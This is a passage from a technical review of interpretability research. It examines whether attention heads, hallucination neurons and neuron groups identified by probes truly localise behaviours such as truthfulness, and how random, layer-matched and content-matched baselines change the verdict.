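That result alone is not as strong evidence for the diagnosis as it looks, because when Wang and Veitch trained edits at the same random sets of heads from their first comparison, those sets were often just as good. The random heads had done worse the first time because their vectors were poor, and the probed heads' large advantage mostly disappeared once both groups had good vectors.

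The budgets were still not identical. The vector $b$ is limited to the chosen heads, but $a$ covers every head in the layer, so an edit that writes at one head can still use information from the other 31. The number of trainable parameters therefore also depends on how many layers contain chosen heads. Sixteen random heads fall in about 13 layers on average, which gives 13 × 4,096 + 16 × 128 = 55,296 trainable parameters. Sixteen heads in eight layers would give only 34,816. If the probed heads were in fewer layers than the random heads, the random arm had more trainable parameters. A stricter version would use a constant strength in place of $a \cdot o$, leaving 2,048 trainable parameters for any set of 16 heads.

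### One head at a time

A set of 16 heads might be large enough to produce any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch drew 24 single heads at random and trained an edit for each. Five of these edits matched the unrestricted edit, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

This result helps explain why random sets of 16 did so well. If 5 in 24 heads are sufficient on their own, a random set of 16 has a $1 - (19/24)^{16}$, or about 98%, chance of containing at least one. The sample is small, so the true share of sufficient heads could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 42%, but even at 7% about two-thirds of random sets would contain one. Comparing sets of 16 is therefore unlikely to detect a good diagnosis, for much the same reason that differences between layers didn't show up in ROME's near-perfect scores.

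The test also shows that location matters to some extent, because edits at 19 of the 24 random heads fell short of the unrestricted edit. Some of the five that matched it may have done so by chance, since they were the best of 24 noisy results. A better test of the diagnosis would train a single-head edit at each of the 16 probed heads and count how many match the unrestricted edit. If 12 did, the probes would be useful for choosing heads, but three or four would be about the same rate as for random heads.

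### Does a trained edit install the behaviour?

One might object that training can put truthful answers into a part of the network that had nothing to do with them before, so success at random heads shows how powerful the training is and is not evidence of where the model's own truthfulness resides. The objection has some force, as it does for ROME, and 6,560 pairs of answers are plenty of data for training an edit.

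But the objection applies equally to the targeted arm. If training can install truthfulness at a random head, it can also install it at a probed head, so a successful edit at the probed head is no evidence for the diagnosis either. Wang and Veitch argue that a successful edit trivially shows that one can change the behaviour from that location, while a claim such as "we can monitor truthfulness by watching these heads" requires the location to be unique or at least necessary. They see no useful sense in which a behaviour is localised at a location that is no better than a random one, and they don't claim that truthfulness resides in the random heads.

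The ITI recipe uses a mean difference, which comes from the model's own activations and is therefore much less able to install something new. But the recipe also gives random heads worse vectors, so it can't show whether an advantage for the probed heads comes from their location or their vectors. To test separately whether the unmodified model relies on the probed heads, researchers could remove the true-or-false information from them, without training anything, and check whether truthful answers decline more than when they remove it from random heads. Redundancy among the heads could still hide the damage.

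The baselines in these experiments therefore answer different questions.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads with mean-difference vectors | Do probes help someone who will use this recipe? | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Random sets with trained edits | Does a good edit have to be at the probed heads? | No, random sets often did as well |
| All heads with a trained edit | How much can this kind of edit achieve? | About as much as at the 16 probed heads |
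| Single random heads with trained edits | Can a very small edit succeed without a diagnosis? | Sometimes, in 5 of 24 cases |

Researchers have good reason to use the probes if they only want to steer a model with ITI, but they need the baselines with trained edits to claim that 16 heads are responsible for truthfulness.

### The multiple-choice advantage

Wang and Veitch found that trained edits at the probed heads still scored slightly better than trained edits at random heads on one measure, the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, although the gap was smaller than with ITI. In this version, researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers, instead of having it write one, and count a question as correct if a true answer is the most probable.

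This measure can improve even when the model's writing doesn't change. If an edit raises the probability of a true sentence from 0.001 to 0.003 and leaves a false one at 0.002, the multiple-choice answer becomes correct, but the model may still write a false sentence that wasn't one of the choices. The probes were also trained on fixed answers, so it isn't surprising that the heads they select have more influence on the probabilities of fixed answers.

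In an earlier study, *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) found a larger advantage on the same measure. They trained a constant vector for each chosen head and compared several ways of choosing the heads. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA, in per cent, and the improvement from random heads as a share of the improvement from probed heads.

| Model | No edit | Random heads | Probed heads | Share achieved by random heads |
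|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 94% |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 63% |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 92% |

The gap of 10.5 points in Llama 2-7B is the best evidence here that the probed heads can matter even with trained vectors. Yin and colleagues also tried other ways of drawing random heads and reported the one that worked best, which made the baseline harder to beat. But they gave only one figure per model for random heads, without the spread between draws, so an unlucky draw could account for some of the gap. On CLUTRR, a test of reasoning about family relationships, random heads beat the probed heads in all three models, by 1.2 to 3.1 points.

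*REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence on how much vector quality matters. It replaces ITI's linear probes with a more elaborate way of ranking heads. In Llama 2-7B, the new ranking raised multiple-choice accuracy from 32.9% to 39.3% with mean-difference vectors, but only from 58.1% to 59.6% with trained ones. The choice of heads therefore mattered about four times as much with the cruder mean-difference vectors. The method also gives more weight to higher-ranked heads, but in the chat version of the model, equal weights did almost as well with the same 48 heads (36.9% against 37.0%).

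### Steering along probe directions in later models

ITI itself has not worked well on newer models. Zhan and colleagues found that it lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 39.5% to 30.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 38.6% to 36.7% in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. They suspect the cause is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation. When they applied mean-difference vectors to the heads selected by their own method, both models improved, so the problem was at least partly ITI's choice of heads.

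In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction that detects wrong answers can also correct them. They used 500 trivia questions and seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They intervened on the residual stream rather than on heads. For each model, they found the layer where a probe best predicted whether the answer would be wrong and computed a mean-difference direction there. They added this direction at one position, after the model had read the question and before it wrote the first word of its answer. Strengths ranged from −3 to +3 standard deviations. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

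Their baselines tested only detection. They compared the probes with two measures taken from the model's output: its confidence in the words it wrote and the entropy (spread) of its predictions. In the five largest models, confidence detected wrong answers better than the probe did. For Pythia-6.9B, confidence ranked a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one 76% of the time, compared with 66% for the probe. The probe's advantage is that it works before the model has written anything.

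Roy and colleagues did not report a test of steering with random directions. This hardly matters for the question of targeting, because the probe direction corrected no answers and a random direction can't correct fewer, so the probe direction can't have had a positive targeting advantage. The more important omission is an intervention already known to work. The study's edits were much weaker than ITI's, which moved 48 heads by 15 standard deviations at every generated token. It is also odd that steering corrected no answers even when the model generated its words partly at random, since a few wrong answers should then become right by chance. Reporting how often steering changed an answer at all would help show whether the direction was useless or the intervention had almost no effect.

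Other recent studies also found that detecting a problem was easier than correcting it, though the gap was less stark. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that probes distinguished hazardous cases from benign ones almost perfectly, but the best steering method corrected only 19 of 79 missed hazards and broke 4 of 65 correct detections. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model of only 3 million parameters on arithmetic puzzles. Probes could detect whether it was on course for a right answer, but neither probe directions nor mean differences consistently improved its reasoning. Neither did vectors trained directly to make correct final answers more likely, so training an edit doesn't guarantee that it will work.

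Accurate probes may also be too common to show which heads to edit. *HalluTracer* (2026) reports that one randomly chosen head per layer detected hallucinations nearly as well as the head with the best probe. In *RealControlBench* (2026), hundreds of heads tied for the highest probe accuracy on an instruction-following task, far more than the 48 that ITI was supposed to select, so the tie-breaking rule determined which heads were chosen. The paper suggests choosing heads by the measured effect of intervening on them. That may well improve steering, but a test of whether targeting helps would then need to give the random-head baseline an equally long search.

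Steering can also fail where the diagnosis looks sound. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) traced wrong plus or minus signs in models' calculations. In all five models steered, late layers wrote the sign. Subtracting one direction from the residual stream reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B on calculus problems, while random directions of matched size and interventions at control layers had no effect. The same method reversed almost none in Phi-4, although the late layers were just as clearly involved. Phi-4 spreads the decision over about 15 layers and favours the wrong sign by a much larger margin, so removing one direction rarely changes the sign.

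## Hallucination neurons: comparing with the same number of random neurons

Trained edits are hard to compare because every random set of heads needs its own training. Scaling neurons is simpler because the same factor can multiply any set of neurons, so the random arm only needs as many neurons as the targeted arm. Studies of hallucination neurons, whose activity predicts false answers, show that the comparison can still go wrong when the counts match.

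### Selecting neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, put trivia questions from a dataset called TriviaQA to six open models, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For each token of a response, they then measured how much each neuron contributed to the output of its MLP, using a score called CETT:

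$$\mathrm{CETT}_j = \frac{|z_j|\,\lVert w_j\rVert}{\lVert m\rVert}$$

Here $z_j$ is the neuron's activation, $w_j$ is the column of the second MLP matrix that this activation multiplies, and $m$ is the MLP's whole output. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a column of length 0.5, in a layer whose output has length 30, scores 1.5/30, or 0.05. The score does not depend on direction, so two neurons that push the model towards opposite answers can score the same.

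Gao and colleagues averaged these scores over the tokens that state the answer and trained a linear classifier on them to recognise false answers. Right answers and the filler words around both kinds of answer served as counterexamples. Training minimises the classifier's prediction error plus an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$, on its weights $\theta_j$. The penalty drives most weights to exactly zero, and the neurons with positive weights are the H-neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, about one neuron in 10,000 is an H-neuron, or roughly 35 of 348,160.

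As a baseline, Gao and colleagues trained classifiers on the same number of random neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the H-neuron classifier correctly labeled 76.9% of TriviaQA answers as true or false, compared with 62.0% for the random-neuron classifier. The H-neuron classifiers were more accurate in nearly every comparison. The clear exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where the H-neuron classifier scored 43.1% and the random-neuron classifier 50.6%.

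The choice of $\lambda$ matters for any later intervention because Gao and colleagues picked the value that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA performance with the H-neurons suppressed. The targeted set was therefore chosen partly for how well the model performs without it. A fair comparison would also let researchers discard sizes of the random set that damage performance.

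### Scaling without a random arm

To test whether the H-neurons influence behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models accepted a false premise, followed misleading information in the prompt, gave up a right answer when challenged, or complied with a harmful request. Compliance rose by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit increase in the factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones.

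Suppressing the neurons lowered compliance and amplifying them raised it. This is some evidence for the diagnosis, because general damage would probably have pushed behaviour the same way in both cases. But Gao and colleagues reported a random-neuron baseline only for detection, not for scaling, so their results can't show how much compliance would rise after scaling 35 random neurons by a factor of three.

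An online replication, *Detection Is Not Enough*, has since added this comparison for Gemma 3 4B, with 38 neurons in each set. Amplifying the H-neurons raised compliance with misleading context by 4.5 points (95% interval 2.9 to 6.1), according to the project's page *Core story*. That is a little over 2 points per unit of scaling. Random sets averaged 0.02 points per unit (interval −0.11 to 0.16), according to *Current results*. In one version of the test, strong amplification made the model write out its answers instead of giving a letter, and the scoring program couldn't read them, so compliance seemed to fall.

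There is thus good evidence that the H-neurons influence compliance, but it doesn't show that adjusting them corrects factual errors. Gao and colleagues conclude that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough for effective control.

### The precedent of knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues had proposed that two to five "knowledge neurons" hold a given fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, reassessed the idea. The method scores a neuron by following the probability $P$ of the right answer as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value $w$:

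$$w\int_0^1 P'(\gamma w)\,d\gamma = P(w) - P(0)$$

The right-hand side is the drop in the answer's probability when the neuron is set to zero. Suppressing a high-scoring neuron on the prompts used to score it will therefore almost certainly lower that probability, and random neurons not selected by this score will almost certainly look weaker.

Changing the model's answer was much harder. Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%, with the lowest for GPT-J on CounterFact, where ROME rarely fails. They also used the method to find neurons for grammatical number, such as "this" versus "these", and editing those neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices.

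### Nine selected neurons against nine random ones

Cavus and colleagues re-examined H-neurons in September 2026 and measured factual accuracy, so their experiment is the closest of these to a test of repair. They used Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They matched the random neurons to the selected ones layer by layer and ran 500 questions per condition with five random seeds.

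| Model and questions | Neurons | Unmodified | Selected × 0 | Selected × 2 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 9 | .496 | .472 | .490 | .482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ (biomedical) | 7 | .486 | .477 | .467 | .504 |

If these neurons cause false answers, suppressing them should raise accuracy. Instead, it lowered accuracy in both models, by 2.4 and 0.9 points, so it did not repair the errors. Doubling the neurons also lowered accuracy, which looks more like the effect of disturbing the model than of controlling hallucination. Cavus and colleagues didn't check whether the intervention damaged the model's general abilities, and they name this check as the most important follow-up.

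The scoring may have hidden some benefit. The judge counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that became more cautious would lose points for withdrawing right answers and gain none for withdrawing wrong ones. The make-up of the set could also matter. Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, whereas the re-examination describes keeping every neuron with a non-zero weight. Some of those might be more active during true answers, and suppressing them would then be a mistake. (The documentation of Cavus's software, hprobes' *How It Works*, describes the positive-only rule.)

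Cavus and colleagues conclude that suppression has a significant effect that random neurons don't reproduce. Their significance test doesn't support the claim about random neurons, because it compares suppression only with no intervention. The test, McNemar's, compares the number of answers that changed from right to wrong with the number that changed from wrong to right. It gave p < .001 for Gemma and p = .026 for MedGemma.

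The MedGemma result is doubtful even as a test against no intervention. A change of 0.9 points on 500 questions is four or five answers. If five answers changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, the exact p-value would be $2 \times 0.5^5$, or .0625. The reported .026 probably comes from pooling the five seeds into 2,500 answers. If the seeds reused questions, those answers aren't independent and the p-value is too small.

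The paper also never states which factor it applied to the random neurons. A factor of 1 changes nothing, so it should have given Gemma about .496 instead of .482. If the factor was 0, random neurons lowered the score by 1.4 points and selected neurons lowered it by 2.4. Random neurons then account for more than half of the damage, and the difference is about five questions in 500. If the factor was 2, the right comparison is with .490, which means random neurons did more damage than the selected ones and suppression had no random baseline.

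MedGemma scored 1.8 points higher with random neurons modified than it did unmodified. Modifying seven arbitrary neurons out of 348,160 is unlikely to improve its medical knowledge, so the difference is better read as a rough indication of how much these accuracies vary by chance. It is twice the size of the effect that the paper calls significant.

### Testing the two arms against each other

Targeted suppression can differ significantly from no intervention when random suppression does not, even if the two don't differ significantly from each other. Testing a diagnosis therefore requires comparing targeted and random suppression directly, with the same suppression factor and on the same questions. It also requires enough random sets of neurons. If each of the five seeds drew a new random set, the smallest possible p-value from a rank test would be 1/6.

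Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues made the direct comparison in *Readable but Not Controllable* (July 2026). They steered four models on four sets of medical questions and measured how far the output moved, which they call the swing.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Swing with selected neurons | 0.012 | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| Swing with random neurons | 0.008 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
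| Difference | 0.0042 | −0.0002 to 0.0096 |

The third row shows that the selected neurons' advantage over random neurons could be zero or slightly larger than the random swing itself, so the first row alone doesn't establish that the selected neurons matter. The swing also counts any movement, whether or not answers improved. When Vankadaru and colleagues increased the steering strength, the probability of a correct answer stayed about the same.

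They also ran a McNemar test for each of the 16 pairs of model and dataset, this time comparing targeted steering with the controls on the same questions. None was significant after correction for multiple tests. Several had little chance of reaching significance because there were so few errors. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gave only 89 false answers on one dataset, and the fifth of the data reserved for testing would contain about 18 of them. The lack of significance is more informative for the datasets where errors were common.

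Earlier in the year, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, had found an even smaller effect. They selected H-neurons separately for six domains, from trivia and law to code, and scaled them by factors from 0 to 3 in three models. When they set the neurons to zero, the hallucination rate rose by 0.0019 (p = .316) instead of falling. With 200 questions per domain and three models, this is a net increase of about seven hallucinated answers in 3,600. Scaling random neurons barely changed the rate at any factor.

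They also included a deliberately wrong target, suppressing neurons selected for one domain while testing another. This changed the rate by +0.0001. It was a sensible way to test the choice of neurons, since classifiers trained in one domain did poorly in others. The classifiers' average AUROC, the chance of ranking a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one, fell from .783 to .563.

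Vaddi and Vaddi drew their random neurons uniformly from the whole network, without matching the layers of the selected neurons. This would be a serious flaw if the selected neurons had outperformed the random ones, because they might have been in more influential layers. But intervening on the selected neurons achieved almost nothing, so a layer-matched baseline could not have revealed a useful repair. However, the experiment doesn't include an intervention known to work, and most of its domains involve classification, such as judging the sentiment of financial news, rather than recalling facts.

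### How set size changes the comparison

Researchers who compare against the same number of random neurons must still choose that number. In their detection experiments, Vankadaru and colleagues trained classifiers on different numbers of neurons, $k$, from one layer, using either the neurons that best separated true from false answers or a random choice. The selected neurons were clearly better when $k$ was below about 50, but random neurons did about as well by about 300. In Llama-3.1-8B, 500 random neurons reached an AUROC of .859, close to the .863 of the best selected set and above the .815 of the entire layer.

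Redundancy can produce such a curve. Suppose every neuron carries a noisy copy of one shared signal, with strength $a$, and the noise in each copy is independent. Combining $k$ neurons averages the noise away, and the AUROC is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1 + 1/(k a^2)}}\right)$$

where $\delta$ measures how well the shared signal itself separates true from false answers. The table assumes $\delta = 1.19$, which caps the AUROC at .80, and strengths of 0.5 for selected neurons and 0.15 for random ones.

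| Neurons in each set | Selected | Random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | .76 | .64 | .12 |
| 50 | .79 | .73 | .06 |
| 300 | .80 | .78 | .01 |

(The gaps are calculated from unrounded values.) In every row, each selected neuron is more than three times as sensitive as a random one. Researchers examining the same network would call the signal localised if they used nine neurons per set and distributed if they used 300.

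Enlarging the set of suppressed neurons can make a real effect harder to detect. In a hypothetical example, suppressing any one of ten selected neurons raises the log-odds of the right answer by 0.05, while suppressing a random neuron shifts them by 0.05 in an arbitrary direction. Suppressing all ten selected neurons adds 0.5. Suppressing ten random neurons adds nothing on average, because their effects can cancel, and the typical deviation is $0.05\sqrt{10}$, or 0.16, so the selected set stands out. If the researcher enlarges the set to 300 and the other 290 neurons are no better than random, the average gain is still 0.5, but random sets of that size typically deviate by 0.87, so a correct diagnosis of the ten neurons would be hard to detect.

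Researchers can reduce the bias from choosing the number of neurons after seeing results by fixing that number in advance, or by reporting results at every number tested for both the targeted and random neurons. If they choose the number at which the targeted neurons do best, they should do the same for each random draw. For example, for each draw they can put all the eligible neurons in random order, test the first 10, 50 and 300, and keep the best result, just as they do for the targeted ranking.

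### One selected set among many

An L1 classifier can return a short list of neurons even when many other lists would have worked as well. Suppose two neurons always have the same score, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is $|1| + |0| = 1$ if one neuron gets all the weight and $|0.5| + |0.5| = 1$ if they share it equally, so in real data, small chance differences can determine which neuron is selected. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so it spreads the weight over both neurons.

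Cavus and colleagues looked for this problem in Gemma 3 4B. Across three datasets, 19 of 22 selected neurons had an absolute correlation above .7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. Each neuron's strongest correlation was between .61 and .97. When they switched to an L2 penalty and took the same number of top-ranked neurons, the new lists contained between none and a quarter of the original neurons.

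They also refitted the classifier on resampled data and compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear in either list. The average similarity was between .45 and .69. Vaddi and Vaddi found a similar average, .467, when they changed only the random seed. At that level, two lists of ten neurons share six or seven.

If each of nine neurons had one interchangeable partner, there would be $2^9 = 512$ equally good sets, and naming any one of them as the diagnosis would be too specific. But the selection isn't wholly arbitrary, because the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists for Gemma share four neurons, far more than chance would produce. One of the four, in layer 16, also appears on MedGemma's BioASQ list. Cavus and colleagues suggest testing that neuron alone but haven't done so.

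The figure of 19 in 22 needs its own baseline. If most neurons in the network have a close partner, we can learn little from the figure about hallucination neurons in particular, although it would still undermine the claim that these exact neurons are responsible.

Close partners also complicate the intervention, because suppressing one neuron may achieve little if its partner continues to supply the same information. A null result therefore doesn't rule out the whole cluster. But partners aren't always substitutes. The correlation reflects how much two neurons contribute, and CETT discards the direction of what they write, so two neurons could become active on the same questions and push the answer in opposite directions.

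Cavus and colleagues propose drawing the comparison neurons from those that correlate strongly with the selected ones. This control would help here, but they haven't run it. In its simplest form, the researcher replaces each selected neuron with a strongly correlated one outside the set, applies the same factor, and repeats this with different replacements. The researcher also runs the ordinary comparison with random neurons.

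Suppose suppressing the selected neurons corrected 30 of 100 wrong answers, suppressing their partners corrected 29, and suppressing random neurons corrected 5. The selected neurons would belong to a useful group, but they would be interchangeable with other members of it. If suppressing the partners corrected only 6, the selected neurons would have an influence that their correlation with false answers doesn't explain. That would be much better evidence for the original diagnosis than outperforming random neurons alone, provided that the partners are about as active as the neurons they replace. Correlation ignores scale, so a closely correlated partner may contribute only a tenth as much.

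## Neuron groups in factual questions: which random neurons to draw

The studies of hallucination neurons used as many random neurons as targeted ones, and some also matched the two groups by layer. That still leaves thousands of neurons to draw from, and the result of the comparison can depend on which ones are eligible. In one experiment on capital cities, a selected group easily beat random neurons, even though its activity was almost the same whichever city the question was about.

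### The Lion King neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay arguing that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is to follow. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features that many researchers extracted with separately trained networks.

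*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines one example from the essay. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, answers a riddle about the Pride Lands with "Scar". An attribution graph, which maps the components that contributed to an answer, pointed to a "Lion King" group of 18 neurons. When Goodfire removed them, the model answered "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 after this removal, compared with 0.91 when Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

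This makes it unlikely that removing 18 arbitrary neurons would change the answer. But the public write-up doesn't explain how Goodfire chose the group size or what "removing" a neuron involved. With only one random set, the rank p-value also can't be below 1/2. It is unclear whether removing fewer or different neurons would have had the same effect.

Yavuz didn't have enough memory to run Qwen3-32B, so these experiments use four models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and groups of 12 neurons. Such a group has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test them all. Like Goodfire's example, the experiments start with right answers and try to damage them, so none of them is a repair. They measure the margin

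$$m = \text{logit(right answer)} - \text{logit(alternative)},$$

where a logit is the score that the network converts into a probability. An effect of 0.27 means that the intervention removed 27% of the original margin. Above 1, the model prefers the alternative, and the answer has flipped.

### Twelve neurons with nearly constant values

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals, each with two options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two layers by measuring or estimating how much the margin fell when each was set to zero. Setting all 12 to zero removed 27% of the margin. Setting 12 layer-matched random neurons to zero removed about 0%.

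The group also passed other common checks. The effect of a subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' separate effects, and neurons chosen on the first ten questions removed 24% of the margin on ten new questions.

As a content-matched control, Yavuz then gave the same neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions. The margin changed by an average of 0% (95% interval −1% to 1%) when the other question had the same correct letter, and by about 1% in the model's favour when it had the other letter.

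The activations explain why. Their typical size was 2.53, but a neuron's activation on one question typically differed from its average on the others by only 0.12, or about 5%. One can split the activation of neuron $j$ on question $q$ into a constant part and a part that depends on the question:

$$z_j(q) = c_j + d_j(q)$$

If the margin responds to each neuron in proportion to a sensitivity $g_j$, the two interventions change it by

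$$\text{zeroing: } \sum_j g_j\,\bigl(c_j + d_j(q)\bigr), \qquad \text{swapping: } \sum_j g_j\,\bigl(d_j(q) - d_j(q')\bigr),$$

where $q'$ is the other question. Comparing the group with random neurons shows only that the first sum is unusually large. As with knowledge neurons, the selection method almost guarantees this. The constant part can make it large by itself. Here the question-specific part would account for perhaps one or two per cent of the margin.

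The random arm therefore shows only that these 12 neurons matter more to the margin than most neurons in those layers. This isn't evidence that the 12 store the fact that Paris is the capital of France. One warning sign was that the same neuron, number 692 in layer 14, had the strongest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the two options.

A repair could succeed for the same reason. Suppose a neuron always pushes the model towards option B. Zeroing it would correct questions where the model had wrongly chosen B by a narrow margin, while zeroing random neurons would correct none. The neuron would be a cause of those errors, but it would be wrong to conclude that it encodes a false belief about Stockholm. Zeroing it would also make the model fail questions where it had correctly chosen B by a narrow margin.

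### Patching the first step of a two-step question

The second study is closer to the Lion King example. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba, known as the bridge, and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such two-step questions and kept those that a model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1. For each question, Yavuz recorded activations on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied 12 of them into the last token of the two-step question.

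| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped by selected neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Answers flipped by random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Margin removed, donor from the same chain | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Margin removed, donor from another chain | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| Flipped chains with two separate sufficient subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

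The percentages are medians. A flip means only that the bridge's first token scored higher than the answer's first token. When the patched models wrote out their answers, they began with the bridge in 9, 9 and 8 chains. This stricter count excludes one of Qwen3-1.7B's flipped chains, where the bridge was "Einstein" but the model began with "Albert Einstein".

Yavuz drew one random set per chain, which is too few to support a claim about any single chain, but the results across chains are more convincing. In Qwen3-1.7B, ten answers flipped with the selected neurons and not with the random ones. If the selected set were equivalent to another random draw each time, all ten differences would favour it with probability $1/2^{10}$, or about .001. But Yavuz chose the 12 neurons for each chain after testing 300 promising ones individually. A random baseline with the same search would test 300 random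 neurons from the same layers and choose 12 by the same rule. The selected neurons' effect wasn't just chance on one prompt, though, because the ranking of subsets by effect was almost the same when Yavuz reworded the question (a median correlation of about .98).

In the fourth row, the donor (the run that supplies the activations) came from a different chain. Its activations had nothing to do with Simba, yet they removed about half as much of the margin as the matching ones. Part of the original effect therefore comes from disrupting "Scar" and doesn't depend on supplying "Simba". The exact share is uncertain because this donor was also a full two-step question, while the main patch used a first-step question. A cleaner control would use another chain's first-step question, such as where the Eiffel Tower is.

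Yavuz also tested the neurons selected for one chain on another, this time with donor values that suited the new chain. This removed only 9% to 18% of the margin, so these neurons, unlike the 12 in the capitals study, mattered much more for their own chain.

The last row concerns whether the subset of neurons that flips an answer is unique. In 17 of the 28 chains that flipped, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 chains with an original margin below 4 and in 4 of the 13 above it, although Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing the Qwen results. For the Lion King chain, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. If answers that win by a small margin are easy to overturn in several ways, the same should hold for wrong answers, so a report on a repair should include the original margin.

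### From damage to repair

The controls apply to repairs better than the success rates do. When these models fail a two-step question, they often answer with the bridge, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Disrupting the second step may be enough to change "Scar" to "Simba", but changing "Denmark" to "Copenhagen" requires the model to complete a step it missed. A method that breaks 28 of 32 right answers may therefore repair far fewer wrong ones.

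A researcher could also use Yavuz's chains to test this. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 40 single-step questions correctly but only 12 of the 20 two-step ones. For the failures, the researcher could copy activations from the second-step question, such as "What is the capital of Denmark?", into the selected neurons. In the random arm, they would copy the same number of activations into random neurons. In the content-matched control, they would copy values from "What is the capital of Nepal?" into the selected neurons.

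### Six ways to draw the comparison

The possible comparisons run roughly from lenient to strict. The first five apply the intervention to different neurons, while the last uses the same neurons with different values.

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out | Real effect it may wrongly remove |
|---|---|---|
| Any neurons in the network | Changing this many neurons anywhere would work | None |
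| Random neurons from the same layers | The layers matter, but the choice within them doesn't | A correct diagnosis of the layer |
| Random neurons with similar activity or weight norm | The selected neurons just write larger vectors | A correct diagnosis that the neurons are too active |
| Correlated partners | Any member of a cluster would work | A correct diagnosis of the cluster |
| Neurons selected for a wrong entity | Any neurons that pass this kind of selection would work | A mechanism that several entities share |
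| The selected neurons with values from another question | Any realistic change to these neurons would work | A cause that is the same in every question |

The third column matters because the targeting advantage is a difference, so anything the random arm shares with the targeted arm is subtracted, even if it is part of the true cause. Suppose zeroing the selected neurons repairs 25 of 100 wrong answers, zeroing layer-matched neurons repairs 20, and zeroing neurons drawn from anywhere repairs 3. The advantage is 5 answers over layer-matched neurons and 22 over neurons from anywhere. Both figures are correct, because choosing the layer helps much more than choosing neurons within it. The layer-matched comparison would be wrong for a researcher who had only claimed to find the layer, since it subtracts the layer's effect.

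The size of a neuron's contribution depends on both its activation and the norm of its output weights, as in the CETT score, so matching neurons on only one of the two can leave the arms unequal. The draw must also ignore how much each neuron affects the answer. In the capitals study, Yavuz included a comparison group of highly active neurons with low estimated effects. Such a group can show that high activity isn't sufficient, but it is too weak to serve as a random arm because its members were chosen for having little effect.

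The correlated partners that Cavus and colleagues proposed for hallucination neurons are a good comparison when the diagnosis identifies exact neurons. If it identifies a cluster, the partners belong in the targeted arm.

### Attention heads: when matching changes the verdict

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) compared several kinds of random draw on the same components, the attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. Each of their 12 sets contained 100 heads, about 9% of the total, chosen by how strongly they attended to the relevant part of an image. The sets differed in question wording, images, and the tokens at which the researchers measured attention.

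They tested every set in two ways. In the steering test, they forced the heads to attend to the part of an image that showed the right answer, then to a part that showed a wrong one, and compared the right answer's probability in the two cases. In the masking test, they stopped the heads from attending to the image at all. The masking score is how much this lowered the right answer's probability, minus how much it did so when the image was irrelevant.

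Layer matching can greatly change the baseline, and it doesn't always make the baseline harder to beat. One set of heads had a steering score of 0.102. Random heads from any layer averaged 0.331, which makes the set look much worse than chance, but random heads from the same layers as the set averaged 0.084.

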